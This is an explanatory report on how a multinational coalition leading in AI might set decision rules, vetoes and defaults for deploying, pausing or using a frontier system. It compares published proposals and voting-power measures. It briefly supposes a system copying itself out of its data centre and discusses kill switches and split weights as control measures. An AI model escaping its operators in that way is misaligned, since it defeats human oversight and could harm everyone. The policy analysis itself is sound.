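# Decision rules and vetoes in a multinational coalition that leads in AI

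## What a coalition with an AI lead would have to decide

A multinational coalition with an AI lead would be a group of states that jointly own or govern one frontier AI project and whose systems are clearly more capable than any rival's. "Frontier" means at the limit of what AI can do at the time. The members would build and run their systems through a common organisation, the joint project. They would have to decide whether a new system is fit for release, whether to stop work on one that looks dangerous, and what to do with an advantage over other states that may not last. A single government or company settles such questions internally, but the member governments will sometimes disagree, so they need a rule for whose agreement is enough.

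No multinational coalition leads in AI. In November 2026 the three strongest models on a widely used index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all US companies, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). No country other than the United States and China comes close alone, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep some technological independence only by acting together. States have formed AI groups, but none of them owns a frontier model. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) covers the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as a forum for cooperation and governance. Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, reported on the growth of a US-led consortium. In September 2026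 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Most of the evidence about how a coalition would make decisions about a frontier model therefore comes from theory and from institutions that shared control of something else.

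Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one possible coalition, a US-led joint project with nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share sensitive intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four matter to the supply of advanced chips. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Forethought left out Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from, because it believed this would make Chinese participation more likely.

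### Deploying, pausing and using the lead

Deploying a system means selling access to it, giving it to a ministry, or using it for the project's own research. If the coalition wrongly approves a deployment, criminals could use the system to develop a biological weapon, or its operators could lose control of it. This would harm people both inside the coalition and outside it, where they have no vote. Wrongly refusing would deprive the members that paid for the system of revenue, and everyone of whatever good it would have done. How far a deployment can be undone depends on the form of release. An operator can cut off online access within minutes, although that doesn't repair damage already done, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) after strangers have copied them. Speed is the most important commercial consideration. Artificial Analysis noted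 that Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, and a council that took three months over each release would fall well behind a company working at that pace.

Wrongly continuing work could do more harm than wrongly pausing it. A needless pause gives a rival time to catch up, which will matter most to the members that fear that rival most. But if the members continue when they should have stopped, they may create a system that nobody can bring back under control, which would harm everyone, perhaps permanently. They can easily lift a pause, but they cannot recover the lost time. Forethought counts the chance to slow down among the main benefits of a joint project, and suggests that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. The members would have weeks to discuss a planned pause, but only hours if a system were copying itself out of its data centre.

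How long the coalition can pause without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, which the members may well dispute. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October 2026, the gap between the top model and the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights, or plans to) was 12 points, up from 3 on the previous version. A minister who wanted to pause could cite the 12-point gap, while one who wanted to continue could cite the 3-point gap.

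Using the lead against a rival could mean anything from refusing to sell it AI services to sabotaging its data centres. At the mild end, Forethought's plan would have members cut off all AI-related trade with countries that keep training frontier models without permission. Wrongly approving an act against a rival would hurt the rival's population first, and then any member within reach of retaliation, however that member voted. In a confrontation with China, Japan and South Korea would be more exposed than Canada or New Zealand. But they would also be more exposed if the coalition wrongly held back and the rival caught up and turned out to be hostile, so exposure alone does not tell us which way they would vote. Governments can easily lift a trade ban, but they cannot undo an attack or the war that follows it. The coalition can usually take as long as its lead lasts to decide. That may be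 months, though nobody knows exactly, and an attack already under way would shorten it to hours.

### Rules, vetoes and defaults

A decision rule specifies whose agreement is enough for the coalition to act. For example, a rule might require six of the nine members to approve a release. A veto lets one member block a decision alone. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, eleven of the fifteen members voted on 17 September 2026 to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, while two voted against and two abstained. The extension failed because the two opponents, Russia and China, each hold a veto (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

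The default outcome is what happens if the members fail to agree. In the vote on the experts, the default was that their mandate ran out, which suited Russia and China. A year earlier, on the sanctions themselves, the default had worked against them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, any participant could complain that Iran was seriously in breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. France, Germany and the UK complained in August 2025. On 19 September, the resolution to continue the relief got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The sanctions came back on 27 September. Russia and China wanted the relief to continue, but they couldn't use their vetoes because the sanctions returned without a new resolution.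 If one had been required, either country could have vetoed it.

The same thing can happen in the nine-state coalition. Suppose for simplicity that each state has one vote and that any motion needs six votes to pass. Five members want to stop work on a system and four want to continue.

- If the treaty provides that work continues unless members vote to stop, the five fall one vote short and work continues.
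- If the treaty provides that work stops unless members vote to continue, the four fall two votes short and work stops.

Nobody has changed their mind between the two cases. The wording of the treaty alone produced opposite results.

This would not happen under a simple majority of five with all nine voting, because one side or the other always has the five. The default takes effect only when neither side reaches the threshold, and the higher the threshold, the more often that is so:

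| Votes needed, out of nine | Number of members wanting to stop at which the default takes effect |
|---|---|
| 5 | none |
| 6 | 4 or 5 |
| 7 | 3 to 6 |
| 8 | 2 to 7 |
| 9 | 1 to 8 |

The bottom row shows the extreme case, a unanimity rule among nine members. If work continues by default, eight members cannot stop a project that the ninth wants to keep going, whereas if work stops by default, one member can end it against the wishes of the other eight. A government therefore knows very little about its position under a unanimity rule until it knows what happens when the members don't all agree.

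A default also needs someone to carry it out. Russia and China went on to argue at the United Nations that the sanctions mechanism had never been validly triggered. The Council also authorised the panel of experts in 2025 but never approved its members, so for a year the panel could not operate. In AI the equivalent problem is factual control, the practical ability to run, copy or shut off a system, whatever the treaty says. Suppose that work must stop on Friday unless the members renew it, and they do not. If the only working copy sits in one member's data centre and the staff there carry on, the work continues even though the other eight members won the vote. Forethought tries to guard against this by giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, and by splitting the encrypted weights among those members.

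### How much agreement to require

The standard account of how to choose a decision rule comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers one member of a group of N, who has to choose in advance how many members, k, must agree before the group acts. The member expects two kinds of cost. External costs, C(k), are the harm from decisions that others take against its interests. These fall as k rises and reach zero at unanimity, where the member can block any decision that would hurt it. Decision costs, D(k), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the value of good bargains never made. These rise with k. The best rule for that member is the k that minimizes C(k) + D(k).

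Agreement becomes much harder to reach as the decision rule approaches unanimity, because members can hold out. If six of nine must agree and one member demands outrageous concessions, the rest can turn to somebody else. If all nine must agree, the others need every member's vote, so each member can gain by being stubborn. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, by Buchanan and Tullock, gives the example of a zoning rule in some American towns under which a fifth of the neighbouring owners can block a change in the use of a property. Getting 80 per cent of the owners to agree is much easier than getting all of them to agree.

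The easiest way to make a decision is to let one person make it. Buchanan and Tullock distinguish this from a rule under which *any* one person may act for the whole group. They expect that rule to be worse for the average member, because any member could then impose decisions that others don't want. A nine-member coalition that gave each member a complete working copy of its AI system would in practice have adopted the any-member rule for deployment, even if its treaty required seven votes.

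Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold of k has an external cost of 12 × (9 − k) and a decision cost of k². The total cost is lowest at k = 6, where it is 72.

If mistakes are harder to undo, so that the 12 becomes 16, the best threshold rises to eight. If the 12 stays the same but delay is more dangerous, so that the decision cost doubles to 2k², the best threshold drops to three. With both changes, the best threshold is four, and the total there is still 112. No choice of threshold makes the total low for a decision that is both irreversible and urgent.

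Buchanan and Tullock expected a member to insist on near-unanimity for collective decisions that could severely damage it, such as altering or confiscating property rights. Publishing a model's weights or attacking a rival would seem to call for the same rule. A lower threshold will do for selling online access, which the project can withdraw quickly. A few votes should be enough to start an emergency pause, because delay is the main danger and a mistaken pause can be lifted. Lifting it is a separate decision and could reasonably need more votes. These differences fit Buchanan and Tullock's general conclusion that a group should have several decision rules rather than one. They also found nothing special about simple majority, since on their analysis a 51 per cent threshold is hardly better than a 49 per cent one.

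One difficulty in applying the theory to a joint project is the default, meaning what happens if the group makes no decision. Unanimity protects a member from new decisions by the group, but not from an activity that is already running. A state that thinks the current training run is reckless gains nothing from a rule that lets every other member veto a halt. The theory also counts only members' losses. People in India or Brazil would live with the results of a bad deployment, but C(k) excludes their losses unless some member chooses to care about them.

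A larger difficulty is that Buchanan and Tullock assume members cannot predict which side they will be on in later votes. That uncertainty leads each member to prefer rules that are good for everybody. The US would enter the coalition as the country whose companies build the strongest models, so it could guess fairly well which votes it would lose. *The Rule of Unanimity* describes a driller in a similar position. He has more modern equipment than his neighbours and may welcome a common limit on drilling, but he still has reason to worry once a simple majority sets the quotas. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that a dominant group, acting on economic motives alone, would never choose rules that gave weaker members an equal part. Their trade-off is therefore a better guide to what the other eight states should ask for than to what the US would agree to.

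## Proposals for joint AI projects and who decides in each

Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have published several detailed plans for joint AI projects. Most cover membership and cost in far more depth than who could stop a dangerous system.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made one of the earliest proposals, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can do. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis left aside whether governments would agree to this. Later plans for a treaty organisation mostly start with a smaller group of states that already have some reason to trust each other.

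### A European laboratory

*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes a European public laboratory for trustworthy AI modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The founding members would be the EU, its close neighbours and Canada. Each member would send a political representative to a Member Representative Board, which would set strategy and leave daily decisions to the laboratory's leaders. Two boards of independent experts would advise the representatives, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and deploying models. CFG preferred politicians to scientists or industry leaders on the main board because it considered AI already political and thought a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence.

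The members would decide about deployment mostly in advance, by approving a safety framework that sets out what protection each level of capability requires. The laboratory's leaders and the scaling board would write the framework, and the scaling board and the director of security would check that staff followed it. A model that met the framework's conditions would be released by default. If Poland still thought the release was reckless, it would probably have to persuade the other members to change the framework. For strategic decisions, CFG suggests requiring a supermajority of all full members and also of the founding members, and leaves the founders to negotiate the threshold.

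CFG would also let members suspend or expel a state for deliberately obstructing the mission. Other members may see a government that keeps voting against releases as obstructive when it believes it is being cautious, so the founders would need to agree on which votes can never count as misconduct.

Two of CFG's ideas would help with irreversible decisions. The laboratory would publish its early models openly, license riskier ones to vetted companies, and sell only access to the most dangerous, which would stay on its own computers. Releases would become easier to undo as the models became more dangerous. The members would also agree beforehand on what would trigger changes to the governance itself, such as requiring extra approvals once a model passes some threshold. CFG expects they would otherwise have to redesign their institution under tremendous pressure.

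### Votes that follow money

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the Open Global Investment model, in which one or more companies develop AGI and investors worldwide, including governments, buy shares in them. The companies work within safety rules that a government sets, and investors get some protection against expropriation. The model has no treaty organisation and would be quick to start, because the companies already exist and no state has to wait for others to sign. But a government with 3 per cent of the shares could not veto a release, and company law would give it no more say than any other investor with 3 per cent. A company's home state would have much more power over it than a foreign shareholder would, because that state makes the laws the company must obey.

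Forethought's nine-state plan, "Intelsat for AGI", combines a treaty with shareholding. It is named after the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. It aims to develop advanced AI for everybody's benefit while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would promise not to train models above a certain size outside the project without its approval. Countries that stayed out but accepted the same limit would get cheap access, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty.

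Voting power in the project is based on equity. Companies may buy shares, but only countries can vote. The US would hold a small majority of the equity, so it could decide any ordinary question alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, according to the note's summary, the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the condition about founding members. This omission matters because major decisions would then depend only on equity, not on how many countries agreed.

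The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes deploying a model, releasing its weights, choosing the company that builds it, limiting the values that the company may train into it, and enforcing the treaty against others, but not pausing a training run. The list may be incomplete, and the project's scaling policy, which the members would adopt by two thirds of the votes, might require a pause. If the policy did not require one, a pause would apparently be an ordinary decision, which the US could make alone. If the US refused, the other eight founders could not outvote it and would have to rely on the kill switches.

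The US already leads, so it would need a reason to share control. Forethought suggests that partners would share the cost, send researchers who might otherwise refuse to help one country dominate, and give the US priority access to advanced chips. They could also make threats, such as the Netherlands withholding the machines that chipmakers need or the whole group starting a rival project. These threats would be more credible if governments expected an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress once AI systems do most AI research themselves. But Forethought thinks US leaders are more likely to see AI as an invention on the scale of electricity, in which case sharing costs would be a larger part of the appeal. It adds that the threats might not need to be especially credible, since the plan asks so little of the US. Asking so little also makes the plan a weaker check on US power.

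The note presents the whole idea tentatively, as work in progress whose details are almost certainly wrong. The main concerns are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that a multinational bureaucracy would make worse decisions, and that a joint project might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

### Coalitions without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership among "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies with considerable AI resources, because their other options are inadequate. US or Chinese suppliers can cut off countries that rely on their models or take their data, but countries that avoid foreign models fall behind. Open-weight models reduce the dependence but may come with licence restrictions, and building a national champion costs too much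 for one country.

The economic argument for joint training is that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it. Ten countries can split the cost of training one model and then each run it on their own computers, instead of paying ten times for nearly the same thing. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion.

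Some of the blueprint's other evidence is weaker. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the US and China, but this includes people born elsewhere who now work in the US and would have to be willing to leave. It also expected five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because the EU opened the call for tenders only on 30 July 2026, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the blueprint on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends "agile governance" and a few core facilities but doesn't specify a decision rule.

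In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026) asks what it would take for US allies to build a frontier model of their own. He wrote it in June, just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model. The government acted for domestic reasons, and allied countries lost access as a side effect. Leicht's core members are the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given how much they need the US for security, but he would keep inviting them. Other middle powers could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full votes, because Leicht wants to keep decision-making reasonably effective.

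One of the three core members is the EU, which has 27 member states. If the EU needed the consent of all 27 before it could approve a release, any one of them could block the release, whatever the coalition's own treaty said.

The project would look like a private AI company, with about seven founders whom the coalition would choose largely for their research judgement. Each participating country would appoint a "project czar", a politician of roughly ministerial rank with a team of specialists. The czars would warn the company when it was about to cross one of their governments' red lines, and warn the governments when they were hindering its work. Leicht gives the czars no vote or veto, and he doesn't say who would approve a deployment or order a pause. If the French czar called a release unacceptable and the Canadian czar called it essential, the company's leaders would probably decide,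 because they would be running the system.

Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. This includes $275–300 billion for some 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them, $80 billion for what he calls bribes, such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions with data centres, and $65 billion for staff. He says his figures on chips might be off by a lot, but he trusts the order of magnitude. Abecassis and colleagues expected the infrastructure to cost only tens of billions. They hope to save money by choosing research directions well, while Leicht wants to match the planned computing power of a major US lab and also counts salaries and political costs.

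National treasuries would pay most of the $500 billion. Leicht wants members to commit most of their resources irrevocably at the start so that nobody defects. This would also prevent any finance minister from stopping the project by withholding an instalment, which is the only check his plan would otherwise leave members.

Leicht expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others as a *reductio ad absurdum* showing that the project would take too much to ever work. "In the real world," he predicts, "none of this will happen." For now, he thinks allied countries do better to bargain for access to US models.

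The table compares the four designs that are specific enough to put side by side.

| | CFG: CERN for AI | Bostrom: Open Global Investment | Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Leicht: The Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU states, close neighbours, Canada | Shareholders in any country | Nine founders including the US; others may buy in | EU, Canada, Australia; others invited |
| Who runs the project | The laboratory's own leaders | One or more private companies | Companies under contract | The founders of a new state-backed company |
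| Who approves deployment | Staff, under a framework that the members approve | The company, within government rules | Two thirds of votes; in one version also six of nine founders | Not stated |
| Who can stop it | The member board | The company or its home government | Apparently the US alone; perhaps any founder with a kill switch | Not stated |
| Left unsaid | The size of the supermajority | How a foreign government could block a release | Whether a pause is a major decision, and whether one founder may use a kill switch alone | How governments settle a disagreement |

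### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's press release *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Dependence on foreign technology was a theme of the summit where they launched it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said there that both the US and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

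Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory would have 100 million hours a year of computing time on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French press report. That equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop all year, fewer than half the 24,000 in the German supercomputer Jupiter. Leicht's project would have about 260 times as many chips as the laboratory and several hundred times as much money.

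With these resources, EFAI could not match the leading companies by using their methods, and it does not plan to try. It will instead study new kinds of AI, including models of the physical world. Leicht thinks this work is worth pursuing on the side but unlikely to reach the frontier, because a company with far more computing power would probably find any better method first. If he is right, EFAI's members will gain experience running an AI laboratory together, but they will not have a lead in AI to make decisions about.

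EFAI appears to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission called the European Frontier AI Initiative, which had similar aims and structure. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes plans for a non-profit laboratory that would also work on models of the physical world. In January, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the launch was due in late March. If EFAI is the same project, it started about eight months late.

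EFAI has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Having a committee of advisers doesn't determine whether one of the seven governments can block a decision. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, which gave advice on the earlier plan, urged the founders to put both technical and political people on the board and to move away from deciding by consensus. For a laboratory that does open research, the most important decisions are likely to be about what to publish. If the seven governments decide by consensus, a single one could force the release of a dangerous result or block the release of a harmless one, depending on whether results are published by default.

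### The case for and against a joint project

The strongest reason for a joint project is that no single government would control the most capable AI. Forethought argues that each member would fear domination by the others and so demand checks. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a group of them is less likely to seize power than one leader picked at random. This argument is sound but incomplete, because the checks also have to work. Under Forethought's own plan, the US would decide most questions alone and host half of the computing power.

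A joint project could also remove checks that exist now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another, so an employee who distrusts one of them can leave for another, and a government can compare their safety claims. If the members banned frontier training outside the project, those checks would disappear and the project's own rules would have to replace them. Forethought accepts that greater centralisation could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. However, a monopoly would have less reason to race. This trade-off looks good only if the members could stop the project, and whether they could is the weakest part of most of the plans.

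A joint project would be only slightly more legitimate than a US one. The nine founding states in Forethought's plan contain less than a tenth of the world's people, and Forethought calls the selection unrepresentative and unjust to most of the rest. A United Nations project would have a stronger claim to represent them, but Forethought rejects that option because it would be less feasible, would probably require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could be deadlocked in the Security Council. However, China is less likely to join a smaller coalition, and its absence could lead to a race or a conflict.

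The usual objection is that governments are slow. EFAI's apparent delay supports it, and CFG warns that founding a new intergovernmental organisation typically takes years. But EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, because it used an existing legal form in EU law. It then had great difficulty hiring, which it attributed to its small administrative staff and the scarcity of the specialists it needed. These cases are evidence of how long it takes to set up an institution, but not of how quickly its board could decide to halt a training run.

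More members also means more people who could leak or steal the model. CFG proposes keeping sensitive research in one secure facility and giving less trusted partners access only to the rest. But full members would get access to the most sensitive models as well as voting rights, so each new full member would still add to the risk. Private companies leak too. Leicht points out that researchers take techniques with them when they move between US labs, and his plan relies on hiring some of them for that reason. He expects less to leak this way as the labs divide up their work more strictly, so a coalition may come to look less secure by comparison.

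Canada or the Netherlands cannot afford a frontier project alone, so even a small vote in a joint one would give it more influence than it has as a customer. The US had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in 2025, by Abecassis and colleagues' figures, and could carry on without partners. A joint project would give it money, researchers and a safer supply of chips, but it would have to give up some control. The other members need the project much more than the US does, which puts them in a weak position when they negotiate over votes.

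## What a share of the votes is worth

In 1958 the six founders of the European Economic Community (EEC), which later became the European Union, gave themselves different numbers of votes in its Council of Ministers. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, one short of the threshold. But the other five each had an even number of votes, which could never add up to 11, so Luxembourg could never change the result even though it had about 6 per cent of the votes.

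*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that Luxembourg's vote was irrelevant only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the EEC's executive. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six states also had to agree. France, Germany and Italy could reach the required 12 votes together but still needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. This was the only combination of states in which Luxembourg's vote could matter.

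When Denmark, Ireland and the UK joined the European Communities in 1973, Luxembourg went from one of 17 votes in the Council to two of 58, according to the weights in CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*. Its share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but its voting power rose because its votes could now decide the result in some combinations. A government negotiating its place in a joint AI project could easily give something up for a larger share of the votes that never changes a decision.

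### Counting the votes that matter

Voting power is the ability to change a result, so it is natural to measure it by counting how often a member can do so. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) trace this approach to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose and explain it with a wager. Suppose an investor will gain £1 million if a council passes a motion and lose £1 million if it doesn't. She knows the decision rule but nothing about how anyone will vote. If a member offers to sell her its vote, she should pay up to £1 million times the probability that the vote decides the result. In the EEC Council of 1958, France's vote would have been worth up to £312,500, Belgium's £187,500 and Luxembourg's nothing.

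The usual measures of voting power all start from the same counts. If n members each vote yes or no, the council can divide in 2ⁿ ways. Let w be the number of divisions in which the motion passes. Of those w divisions, let d be the number in which a given member is decisive, meaning that the motion would fail if that member alone switched to no.

- Penrose's measure is d / 2ⁿ⁻¹. This is the probability that the member is decisive if all the members vote by tossing a coin.
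- The Banzhaf index is the member's d divided by the sum of d over all members. The indices of all the members add up to 100 per cent.
- Coleman's power to block is d / w, the probability that the member could have stopped a motion that passed.
- Coleman's power to initiate is d / (2ⁿ − w), the probability that the member could have rescued a motion that failed.
- The Shapley–Shubik index adds up (s − 1)!(n − s)! / n! over the divisions in which the member is decisive, where s is the number of yes votes. It equals the member's chance of being the one who reaches the threshold if the members join the yes side one at a time in random order.

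Counting by hand gives these values for the 1958 Council, acting on a Commission proposal:

| | Share of votes | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Power to block | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 71% | 20% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 14.3% | 15.0% | 43% | 12% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns differ so much because only 14 of the 64 possible divisions reach 12 votes. When motions rarely pass, and pass narrowly, a member can block one much more easily than it can get one passed. Which power a member needs depends on what happens if no motion passes. A government that wants a training run to end needs the power to block if the run ends unless the members renew it, but the power to initiate if the run continues until they stop it. In the 1958 Council, France had less than a third as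 much power to initiate as to block.

Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the Banzhaf index to compare different rules, because it measures only each member's share of the total power. In a council of three equal members, each has a Banzhaf index of one third under both simple majority and unanimity. But Penrose's measure is one half under simple majority and one quarter under unanimity, so each member is decisive half as often under unanimity.

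### Thresholds and double majorities

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has 191 members and gives more votes to larger economies. The US has the most, with 16.49 per cent, followed by Japan with 6.14 per cent. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) used the Banzhaf index to calculate each member's voting power on the IMF's Board of Governors for thresholds from 50 to 87 per cent. With a 50 per cent threshold, the US has 23.26 per cent of the power, far more than its share of the votes, and Japan has 5.54 per cent, slightly less than its share. With a 58 per cent threshold, US power falls to 16.94 per cent, close to its share of the votes. Petróczy argues that governments negotiating over voting weights should give as much attention to the threshold, which is usually easier to change.

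A higher threshold also makes the board less able to act. A proposal passes in about half of all possible divisions when the threshold is 50 per cent, but in only 26 per cent of them when it is 58 per cent and 20 per cent when it is 60 per cent.

The IMF's most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes. The US is the only country with a veto, because the other members have only 83.51 per cent between them. This is the most important fact about the rule, but Petróczy's Banzhaf index doesn't show it. At this threshold the index is 2.91 per cent for the US and also for Japan, China and Germany, because it assumes that members vote at random. If all 191 members did that, they would almost never reach 85 per cent, and when they did, they would have very few votes to spare. Japan could then defeat nearly any motion that passed by changing its vote, just as the US could. Real governments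 don't vote at random, and if everyone except Japan supports a motion, it passes with almost 94 per cent.

The veto matters in practice. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, which sets its financial contribution and most of its votes. The increase takes effect only if members with 85 per cent of the quotas consent in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The US was not among them, and the rest could not reach 85 per cent without it. Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026) reported that the increase was still waiting for the US Congress in April 2026. By August the IMF had moved the deadline to 15 November, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other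 Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). The US could block the increase by not replying, because the old quotas remain in force by default. The IMF's Executive Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority of votes cast, so the other members can keep the proposal open but cannot adopt it without the US.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the US lowered its share of the votes over time to let new countries join and to reduce its financial commitment, but protected this veto over major decisions. Similarly, a state with 52 per cent of the votes in an AI project could sell more than a third of them and still block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority.

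A double majority protects small members in a way that weighted votes alone do not. The Council of the EU normally needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The first figure rises to 72 per cent for some decisions, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). With 27 members, 55 per cent means 15 states and 72 per cent means 20. Under the normal rule, any 13 states can therefore block a proposal, however small they are. Large states can block one through the population test, but the treaty requires at least four states for that. Otherwise Germany, France and Italy, which have nearly half of the EU's people, could block proposals by themselves. The Council still needs unanimity on tax and security.

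The IMF amends its founding treaty by double majority. Three fifths of the members, with 85 per cent of the votes, must accept an amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. This gives small countries some protection against amendments they dislike, but it doesn't help them pass one the US opposes.

### Who would decide in Intelsat for AGI

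Forethought's nine-state plan gives the US 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies. Voting power depends on equity, but companies cannot vote. Countries in good standing that never join probably can't vote either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

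The US has a majority even if every point of equity carries a vote, so for ordinary decisions the other eight founders are in Luxembourg's position. Their 15 points would entitle them to a share of the profits but would never change the result of an ordinary decision. This is intentional. The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries influence over "only a relatively small number of decisions" and let the US run the project day to day. Forethought expects this to make the plan more acceptable to the US and less bureaucratic.

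The other founders therefore depend on the two-thirds rule for major decisions. Forethought expects this rule to meaningfully constrain US power. The main text also requires six of the nine founders to agree, but the draft treaty does not. Forethought did not calculate how either version would affect voting power, but the equity split is enough to calculate this.

Until another country buys equity, only the founders vote. They hold 67 points, of which the US has 52, or 78 per cent of the votes. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, so the US could pass any of them alone. It would lose this ability only once more than 78 points carried votes, because 52 is two thirds of 78.

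| Who votes | Points with votes | US share | Could the US pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes, narrowly |
| Founders and countries that buy all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Every point of equity | 100 | 52.0% | No |

If only members vote, the US would need someone else's agreement only after other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points. The project could instead sell those points to companies, and the US would then keep its two thirds indefinitely.

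The US could also make sure of this, because the draft treaty counts both excluding a willing new member and amending the treaty as major decisions. In the first months, the US could use its 78 per cent to keep other buyers out, or to remove the two-thirds rule, without any other founder's consent.

The calculation above assumes that a major decision needs two thirds of the equity that carries votes. If the treaty meant two thirds of all equity, including points that cannot vote or that nobody has bought, a major decision would need 66.7 points. The nine founders together have 67, so if each held more than a third of a point, the US would need all eight of the others, and New Zealand could veto a release. The same treaty could therefore give the US complete control or give every founder a veto, depending on how lawyers read one phrase. The IMF's rule on quota increases avoids this problem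 by specifying the total quotas on a particular date.

Raising the threshold could also constrain the US, but it would have to rise a long way. Suppose the eight smaller founders have equal stakes of 1.875 points each. The US would need only one of them at a threshold of 80 per cent of the founders' votes, three at 85 per cent, and five at about 90 per cent.

### What the founders' condition adds

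Under the main text's rule, a major decision at the start needs two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The US alone has at least two thirds of the votes, so a decision passes exactly when the US and at least five of the other eight founders agree. There are 56 ways to choose five of the eight, 28 to choose six, 8 to choose seven and one to choose all eight. That makes 93 winning combinations out of the 512 ways the nine founders can split between yes and no.

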